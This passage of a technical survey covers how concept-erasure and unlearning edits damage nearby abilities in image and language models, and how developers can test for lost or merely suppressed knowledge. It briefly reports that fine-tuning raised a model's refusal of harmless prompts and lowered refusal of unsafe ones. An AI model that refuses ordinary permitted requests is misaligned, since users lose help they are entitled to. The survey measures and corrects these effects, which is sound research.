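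Pictures that still showed the right concept were often worse, with misplaced body parts, cropping or blur. Eleven people compared pictures of concepts that the edit should have left alone. They generally preferred the original model's pictures to those made after UCE or AdvUnlearn, which adds to the classifier's evidence of damage.

Amara and colleagues also tried adding close neighbors to the retain set. When they erased cats and added tigers and panthers, the neighbors partly recovered, but distortions remained. As they added more neighbors, cats began to reappear. The image classifiers that relearned forgotten examples while recovering similar ones showed the same conflict.

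Removing a concept's synonyms along with the concept itself can reduce distortion in pictures of neighboring concepts. These pictures scored 78.3 for freedom from visual flaws when the edit removed the synonyms too, and 71.9 when it removed only the concept. They scored 71.4 when the edit removed the concept and an unrelated one.

### Side effects in both directions

An edit can change concepts it should leave alone and still fail to remove much of its target. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) measures both problems with the SEE benchmark. SEE combines 79 everyday objects with three sizes, three colors and three materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "small red wooden car", and groups the objects into 11 categories. Erasing "car" should also remove red cars and leave buses intact. The paper tests six methods, four of which also appear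 in the EraseBench table.

The original model drew what the prompt asked for about 92% of the time. After an edit, accuracy on the concepts it was meant to keep fell to between 53% and 67%, with UCE again the best. Accuracy on the erased concept and its variants was still between 23% and 35%. Erasing "blue couch" with any of the methods also stopped the model from drawing a blue chair, but models still drew a red bird after "bird" was erased.

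Both kinds of failure depended on distance from the erased name, measured by the similarity of text embeddings or by the number of attributes that differed. The edits did the most damage to concepts close to the name, including those they were meant to keep, and often left more distant variants intact, even some they were meant to remove. The edits therefore seem to remove a region around the name that doesn't match the boundary of the concept.

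This is clearest with broad categories. After a method had erased "vehicle", researchers asked for specific vehicles, and one appeared in 92% to 95% of cases, compared with 96% for the original model. A developer who tested only the category's name would have concluded that the edit worked. In seven of the 11 categories, specific members still appeared in more than 80% of cases for every method.

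The third side effect is attribute leakage, in which a property of the erased object moves to something else in the picture. After benches were erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird, an error that testing one object at a time can't detect. The original model gave the second object the wrong attribute in 35% of cases, and the edited models did so in 52% to 61%. Saha and colleagues found that attention to the word "wooden" had moved from the bench to the bird.

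The two benchmarks give different estimates of how much damage UCE does, though their rankings are more consistent. UCE lowered scores by only 2 points on similar objects in EraseBench but by about 25 points on the concepts meant to be kept in SEE. SEE's prompts specify more details, which may make them easier to disrupt, but neither benchmark isolates the cause.

### Correcting the erased direction

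In July 2026, Upman and colleagues proposed a way to protect shared structure. Their method, CARE, changes the direction that AdaVD removes. The developer chooses a small bank of concepts to keep, six by default, and records their value vectors as the rows of a matrix $B$. With $M$ concepts in the bank, CARE replaces $t$ with

$$d=\left(\frac1M B^\top B+\gamma I\right)^{-1}t.$$

Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the bank's concepts use heavily. CARE approaches AdaVD as $\gamma$ grows, and as $\gamma$ approaches zero it approaches a projection that leaves every combination of the bank's vectors unchanged, like the null-space projection used for language models.

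CARE needs no training or images. Preparing the bank's vectors takes 1.2 seconds, and generating each image then takes 0.7% longer. Like AdaVD, CARE changes only words whose values resemble the target's. Both methods also leave the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit.

The table compares the two methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For erased concepts, a lower CLIP score means better removal. For kept concepts, a lower FID means better preservation:

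| Concept | Measure | Original model | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy (erased) | CLIP score | 28.5 | 20.3 | 19.4 |
| Mickey Mouse (kept) | FID | – | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Bruce Lee (erased) | CLIP score | 30.8 | 20.7 | 18.4 |
| Tom Cruise (kept) | FID | – | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Van Gogh (erased) | CLIP score | 29.2 | 24.9 | 23.6 |
| Andy Warhol (kept) | FID | – | 8.4 | 8.6 |

CARE was better at both removal and preservation in most of these tests. It was weaker at erasing Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, where Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD.

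The paper's more detailed results raise a doubt about the FID scores. After CARE erased Snoopy, SpongeBob's FID was better than with AdaVD (7.4 against 8.6), but its CLIP score fell from 27.3 to 22.7, whereas AdaVD left it almost unchanged. Upman and colleagues treat CLIP scores for kept concepts as secondary, but a drop that large would normally suggest that the pictures match the name less well. Yet SpongeBob's CLIP score was back at 27.2 when CARE erased both Snoopy and Mickey, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

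### Who chooses the bank

The developer chooses the concepts in the bank, and this choice affects the results. In a test that erased Bruce Lee, the default bank gave a CLIP score of 17.2 for him and an FID of 6.5 for Tom Cruise (lower is better for both). A bank of closely related concepts did worse, at 22.9 and 10.0. Upman and colleagues explain that such a bank also protects what makes the target recognizable. The number of concepts mattered much less, and banks of four to ten gave similar results.

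This is a problem because the benchmarks show the most damage to close neighbors, which are the concepts the developer can least safely put in the bank. A low $\gamma$ has the same drawback. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, Tom Cruise's FID improved to 4.4, but Bruce Lee's CLIP score was 30.0, which means the edit had removed almost nothing.

Concepts outside the bank have no guarantee, even in the projection version, and protecting the bank can make things worse for them. In the three-component example, suppose the bank contains only the generic cartoon, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and the edit applies in full. The table shows how far each erasure moves two other concepts, both of length 1:

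| Concept | Full direction | Corrected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Generic cartoon (in the bank) | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Photo of a dog (outside it) | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The corrected direction relies less on cartoon style and therefore more on dog features. This doesn't have to happen in practice. In the real Snoopy experiment, CARE preserved dogs slightly better than AdaVD, with an FID of 2.0 against 2.3. But the tests for each erasure cover only a handful of kept concepts, out of the many thousands a model can draw.

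### Newer image generators

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the 12-billion-parameter Flux. Its method, BLOCK, replaces a layer that carries the prompt into the generator with a wider one trained to reproduce the original layer's output. Each word activates only 32 features in the new layer. To erase a concept, BLOCK redirects the features that the concept's name activates so that they produce the output for an empty prompt. Training uses 17,600 prompts and no images.

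On Flux, BLOCK removed an unwanted object from 93% of pictures, compared with 87% for UCE. A classifier recognized the other objects 97% of the time after BLOCK and 82% after UCE. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE removed objects more often (84% against BLOCK's 68%) but preserved the others less well (82% against 93%). When the researchers erased up to ten styles one after another, UCE's performance dropped sharply, while BLOCK's declined gradually.

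BLOCK's training prompts normally include all ten styles used in the tests. To see how BLOCK handles styles it wasn't trained on, Kumar and colleagues trained the new layer for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on only five of the ten. For those five, BLOCK removed the unwanted style from 71% of pictures, and the classifier recognized the styles BLOCK should have kept in 70%. For the other five, the figures were 53% and 51%. Some styles are harder to draw or recognize than others, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, a developer using BLOCK should train the new layer on prompts that cover the concepts to remove and as much as possible of what users ask for.

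## Finding the losses that ordinary tests miss

Suppose the medical developer asks a model 1,000 questions before and after an edit, and it answers 700 correctly both times. The score hasn't changed, but the model may not have answered the same 700 questions correctly:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 640 | 60 |
| Wrong before the edit | 60 | 240 |

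After the edit, the model gets 60 of the 700 questions it used to answer correctly wrong, a loss of 8.6%. Its total score is unchanged because it now correctly answers 60 questions that it used to get wrong. If the lost answers concern drug interactions and the new ones concern sport, the edit has made the medical service worse.

### Comparing answers item by item

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts losses and gains separately, because remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. The method doesn't need the original training data, only a record of which questions each model gets right.

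Multiple-choice tests complicate the count, because a lucky guess that later turns into a wrong answer looks like forgetting. With four options, a model that guesses is right once for every three times it is wrong, so 300 wrong answers imply about 100 lucky guesses among the 700 correct ones. For a test with $k$ options and accuracies $a$ and $a'$ before and after the edit, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of apparent losses due to chance as

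$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a').$$

In the example this is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, which is half of the observed 6%.

The correction may well be too small, because it assumes that a lucky guess is no more likely than any other answer to be wrong the second time. A model that guesses again is wrong three times out of four, so 100 lucky guesses could produce 75 apparent losses, more than the example contains. The edited model probably repeats many of the original's guesses, though, which reduces the number. The developer can measure this noise by running the original model twice, with the options in a different order the second time, and counting how many answers change.

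Harmon and colleagues applied their method to almost 30 cases of further training, using 12 public benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and lower than earlier research had suggested. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused the largest losses in culture and general knowledge. Math improved, so an average over all subjects would have partly hidden those losses.

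### What a clean result allows

If an edit breaks a fraction $f$ of the answers to some kind of question, the chance that $n$ random tests all pass is $(1-f)^n$. For $f=0.01$ and $n=300$, this is about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A service that answers 10,000 such questions a day could still have 100 failures a day.

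If a model passes all $n$ trials in a test, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly $3/n$, so ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. This limit applies only to the kind of question in the test, so 300 good answers in English are weak evidence about answers in Spanish.

### Averages over benchmarks

Gains on some benchmarks can hide losses on others, just as they can within a single benchmark. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven tasks each and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. They counted only changes of at least three percentage points as gains or losses. Thirteen of the 14 models got worse on at least one benchmark. But of the 126 scores, 55 improved and only 30 got worse, so an average would often show no overall loss.

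The table shows two of the Qwen models. One trained on medical exam questions and the other on judging whether a sentence answers a question. All scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | Original model | After medical training | After answer judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 93.0 | 1.1 | 94.2 |
| MATH500 (harder math) | 53.2 | 26.4 | 53.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 47.7 | 36.7 | 35.9 |
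| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 84.6 | 82.7 | 73.1 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 50.6 | 87.8 | 85.3 |
| Average of all nine | 64.0 | 56.4 | 71.3 |

After medical training, the model solved 15 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, down from 1,226, while its medical score rose from 63.1% to 75.3%. The average score fell by less than eight points. After training to judge answers, the average score rose by seven points even though the model lost more than 11 points on both TriviaQA and MNLI.

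The large improvement on HellaSwag is suspicious because neither kind of training teaches much common sense. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test, and both training tasks required short answers from a fixed list, so the models may just have learned to answer in the expected form. The same habit could explain the sharp drop on GSM8K, where a model has to work through several steps, but Abro and Tahir don't test this.

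### Repairing a model from its weights alone

Abro and Tahir also propose a repair, called DG-Hard, that uses only the weights before and after training. For each weight matrix, it subtracts the original from the edited version and splits the difference into simple components, each with a strength called a singular value. It leaves components above a cutoff unchanged and discards the rest. Statisticians derived this cutoff to separate a signal from random noise, and for a square matrix it is about 2.86 times the median singular value.

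DG-Hard assumes that the useful part of the training lies in a few strong components, and that the many weak ones are mostly noise from training on small random batches. In one layer of a Llama model, it kept 30 of 3,072 components. The repair took at most three minutes per model on one data-center graphics card.

The obvious alternative is the halfway weight average, which halves every component. The table compares the two across all 14 models:

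| Average result (%) | DG-Hard | Halfway average |
|---|---|---|
| Damage repaired | 80.9 | 76.3 |
| Improvements kept | 73.1 | 55.8 |
| Score on the training task kept | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| Unaffected benchmarks still unharmed | 85.4 | 90.2 |

DG-Hard's main advantage is that it keeps more of the improvements. When Abro and Tahir combine the four measures into one score, DG-Hard gets 83.3 and the halfway average gets 76.4. That comparison slightly favors DG-Hard, because they tested only one mixing proportion and a developer could try several. On another measure, which combines performance on the training task and the other benchmarks, DG-Hard won six of the seven Qwen cases and tied the seventh, while the halfway average won four of the seven Llama cases and tied two. On the model whose math score had collapsed, DG-Hard restored GSM8K to 81.6% and the halfway average restored it to 85.9%. Both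 kept the medical gain.

DG-Hard also reversed some changes in safety. Training Qwen to judge answers raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts that look unsafe from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the repair lowered it to 4.0%.

The medical developer could run this repair without any data, but the experiments don't include an edit meant to remove a behavior. If part of the removal lies in the weak components, the repair will discard that part, and some of the dangerous advice may return. The developer would have to test the repaired model on the 500 bad prompts again, and on paraphrases of them.

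### When multiple-choice scores survive and text prediction doesn't

Even a separate score for every benchmark can miss severe damage if all the benchmarks are multiple choice. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting-MarI*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, on a *Harry Potter* book. They then made it forget the sentences about Hermione, Snape and Ron, one character at a time. The table shows the results after the third character. ARC-Easy is a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%, and perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text:

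| Method | ARC-Easy (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting-MarI | 44.0 | 38.5 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 46.2 | 40.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 42.8 | 61,550 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 44.6 | 34 billion |

Before any forgetting, the model scored about 46% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and had a perplexity of about 31. After forgetting, the ARC-Easy scores of the four methods differed by less than four points, although two of the models could no longer predict ordinary text. The model with the worst perplexity scored higher on ARC-Easy than the one with the best.

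Testing on the retain set didn't reveal the problem either. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, the model correctly predicted 78% of the next tokens in the parts of the book it was meant to keep, up from 66% after the first character. With the KL penalty, the model collapsed suddenly. Its perplexity was still 50 after the second character, so a developer who stopped testing then would have missed the collapse.

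In a separate experiment, plain gradient ascent had the highest MMLU score of any method, at 25%, even though the resulting model's perplexity was about $2\times10^{43}$. The other methods and the original GPT-2 scored 23%. These scores are all close to chance, so none of them measures knowledge.

Perplexity is also an average, the exponential of the mean loss, so a small share of words to which the model assigns almost no probability can raise it enormously. A high value shows that something is wrong but not how much of the model's writing is affected. A developer should therefore look at the losses on individual words and read some of the model's text.

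### What a model can do and what it does

Most benchmarks ask whether a model can find the right answer under good conditions. Users also notice whether it answers at all, in how much detail, and whether it follows instructions. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, divide behavior into three groups and test them with 28 existing benchmarks:

- **Can** covers what the model is able to do with ideal prompting, such as recalling facts, reasoning, and working in several languages.
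- **Will** covers what it does by default, including which requests it refuses and how long its answers are.
- **How** covers how reliably it carries out instructions, for example by producing a required format, using tools, or keeping to earlier commitments in a long conversation.

The reasoning model that corrected itself less often after medical training had changed its default behavior, which a test of medical knowledge couldn't detect.

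Thede and colleagues trained seven models with up to 80 billion weights on legal and medical data. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on a test of instruction following. Its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. (These are percentages of the original score, not percentage points.)

Instruction fine-tuning caused by far the most drift. Scores fell an average of 12.7%, compared with less than 3% for DPO, even when training conditions matched. The biggest changes were often in default behavior. After instruction fine-tuning on legal data, the Gemma models' answers were 39% shorter, and their willingness to attempt underspecified tasks fell by 55%. Llama's performance across languages fell by 29%. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Qwen models generally changed less than Llama and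 Gemma models, though they were weak across languages.

Running DPO after instruction fine-tuning recovered some of the losses. Llama's score for following instructions was 13.5% below the original after fine-tuning and 1.7% below after DPO. But DPO on its own made Llama about 7% less likely to refuse unsafe requests. The safety training that lowered refusals through likelihood displacement also used DPO, so a small average drift doesn't show that DPO is safe.

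These results matter to the medical developer because training on corrected advice is a form of instruction fine-tuning. Mixing in general instructions may not help much. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal data with a general collection of the same size, some abilities declined less and others declined more. LoRA and weight merging reduced the drift, but they also reduced the improvement in legal tasks.

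Not every change is harmful. Some users prefer shorter answers, and a model that declines an underspecified request may be behaving sensibly. CapTrack can detect a change in behavior, but the developer has to decide whether it is harmful.

### Safety scores that depend on the test

Safety tests need a person or program to judge the answers, which adds another source of error. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless data and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts from several benchmarks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged whether each answer was harmful.

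After Qwen3-4B was trained on multiple-choice science questions, it often answered with a single letter, even when someone asked for help with a crime. Llama Guard labeled many of these letters unsafe, so the model's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%, although the model had become incoherent rather than more dangerous.

The choice of benchmark could also reverse a conclusion. After training on school math, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer than the original on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another. A second judge, which checked only whether the model complied with a request, sometimes showed a trend in a different direction from Llama Guard's. The two judges measure different things, because a model can comply in part and still give a safe answer, for example by explaining the risks.

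This makes remedies hard to compare. SafeLoRA, for example, is a safeguard that adjusts LoRA's changes to fit the difference between a model's weights before and after its developer's chat and safety training, so it needs no training data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate version of Qwen3-8B trained with SafeLoRA with the most accurate one trained with ordinary LoRA. On school math, the SafeLoRA version was more accurate (81.6% against 76.8%) and slightly safer. On harder science questions, it was less accurate (75.9% against 77.7%) and gave more harmful answers (9.7% against 5.7%).

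They recommend choosing training settings by how well the model learns its task, then measuring safety and coherence at those settings. Otherwise, a method can look safe because the model barely learned anything. To check coherence, they use a separate model, GPT-2, to measure the perplexity of the edited model's answers. This catches random text but can miss a model that repeats one word, because repetition is easy to predict. A developer should also count repeated phrases.

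### Marking the boundary around the target

An edit has to remove the target however someone asks about it, without changing anything that merely resembles it. Peleg and colleagues call this problem asymmetric because it involves forgetting a few facts while keeping more than anyone could list. Their test collection, SUITE, covers the facts to forget differently from the facts to keep.

For the *Challenger* disaster, it asks about each of 25 facts in three ways. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff *Challenger* broke apart, and a reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question asks about the disaster of January 1986 without naming the shuttle. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them reveals it.

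The questions about what to keep range from close to distant. The closest concern the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Others use the same sentence pattern for an unrelated subject, or the same word with another meaning, as in the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. The table shows how several methods performed after training on a reduced version of SUITE that copies the design of an older collection. This version has only direct questions about the target, and its questions about what to keep cover only related topics. All figures are percentages:

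| Method | Target facts known, direct questions | Target facts known, all questions | Other facts about the shuttle | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 100 | 44 | 86 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0 | 16 | 0 | 64 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 16 | 85 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 0 | 84 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 87 |

RMU and NPO appear to have mostly worked when tested with direct questions, but other questions still reveal almost all the facts. General knowledge stayed level for three of the four methods, but knowledge of the shuttle fell from 44% to 16% with NPO and to zero with the other three methods. Some of the damage depended on the word rather than the subject. Every capitalized "Challenger" triggered RMU's effect, but lowercase "challenger" did not.

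Training on the full SUITE collection improved most methods, but RMU still hid none of the target facts. Peleg and colleagues also tried requests in French and Spanish, role-playing and other tricks not included in the training. These revealed at most two percentage points more of the target facts, so the boundary the models learned seems fairly robust.

### Lost or only suppressed

An ability that seems to be missing after an edit may be lost, meaning the model no longer has the necessary information or skill, or suppressed, meaning the model still has it but ordinary prompts don't bring it out. Users see little difference, but the developer should distinguish the two because a suppressed ability that the model was meant to keep may be easy to restore, and a suppressed behavior that the edit was meant to remove may come back. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026)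 reports that facts a model had supposedly forgotten often remained recoverable.

Three kinds of test can help to tell the two apart.

The easiest check is to try a different prompt. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialized in programming might answer a question about US presidents and then continue with code, which made its answer hard to extract. Showing it a few examples of the expected format reduced the problem, so much of the apparent loss was suppression. Reverse and indirect questions can likewise reveal unwanted facts that were suppressed rather than removed. If a new prompt works, the ability was never lost, but a failure doesn't prove that it was. For example, the GSM8K test on which Qwen scored 1.1% already included eight worked examples, yet the model may still have known how to do the math.

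In the second test, the developer gives the edited model the opening of the original model's answer and checks whether it continues correctly, or compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the remaining words. An edit can turn an answer into a refusal by changing only the first few words, leaving the knowledge intact. In JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues address this weakness by training the model to refuse even after part of the unwanted answer has been given.

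The third is brief retraining. If the edited model regains an ability after a few training steps, it probably still had most of it. One such test is the earlier comparison, in which later training brought back 48% of the facts after one method and 3% after another. The developer shouldn't retrain on the questions used for the test, because any model can memorize those. It is better to retrain on half the lost items, test the other half, and compare the result with facts that the original model never knew.

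Restoring part of the original weights, as DG-Hard and weight averaging do, can't show whether an edit erased an ability or only suppressed it. The original weights contain the ability, so restoring some of them may bring it back even if the edit had completely erased it.

### A test plan without the original data

The medical developer's most useful test is a direct comparison between the original and edited models, with prompts from three sources:

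| Source | What it is good at finding | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text and questions generated by the original model | Changes in its usual habits, formats and subjects | Abilities it rarely shows without a request |
| Public text and benchmarks in many fields and languages | Damage far from medicine, for example in math or code | Habits of this particular model, and private uses |
| Prompts close to the 500 bad ones | Over-refusal, lost medical knowledge, and failed removal | Damage to unrelated abilities |

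The prompts close to the edited one need the most care. If the edit corrects a dangerous answer about a blood thinner, they should include paraphrases, translations and indirect versions of the original prompt, all of which should now get safe advice. They should also include questions about the drug's correct dose, questions about similar drugs, and harmless requests that share only a word with the original prompt. For example, a swimmer who asks how to improve a stroke shouldn't get a warning about blood clots.

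Before the edit, the developer should set aside some prompts from each source for a final test and decide how much damage is acceptable. The developer should also run the original model twice on prompts that call for written answers, to see how much its answers vary by chance.

After the edit, the developer first runs the original and edited models on the same text and calculates the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at every position. For a given text, the result has no sampling noise. Text written by the original model can reveal behavior that the edit removed, and text written by the edited model can reveal new behavior, such as gibberish. No human has to read the texts, so a program can process hundreds of thousands of them, which gives even fairly rare abilities a chance to appear.

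The developer should then sort the texts by the size of the difference instead of averaging. Suppose 990 of 1,000 texts have a KL of 0.01 and ten have a KL of 5. The average is only 0.06, but the ten damaged texts appear at the top of the sorted list. Averaging can also hide a difference within a single answer. If the models disagree only about the number in a dose, with a KL of 4 at that token, the average over a 200-token answer is just 0.02. Sorting answers by their largest difference at any one token would find it.

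For the texts at the top of the list, the developer should have both models write full answers and compare them side by side. A physician should judge the medical answers without knowing which model wrote which. Many of the largest differences on close prompts will be corrections the edit was meant to make, and others will be harmless changes of wording. When an answer has become worse, trying another prompt or giving the model the start of an answer may show whether the ability is lost or suppressed.

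The largest differences show what kinds of damage exist but not how common they are. To estimate that, the developer also needs to score each item in a random sample from each source. If the physician finds no harmful change in 300 random pairs of answers to close prompts, the rate among such prompts is probably below 1%.

If the comparison reveals damage, the developer can add similar prompts to the data that protects the model during the edit, such as the replay text or the sample used to compute a preservation covariance, and redo the edit on the original model. The prompts that revealed the damage are then no longer a fair test, so the final check should use the prompts set aside at the start.
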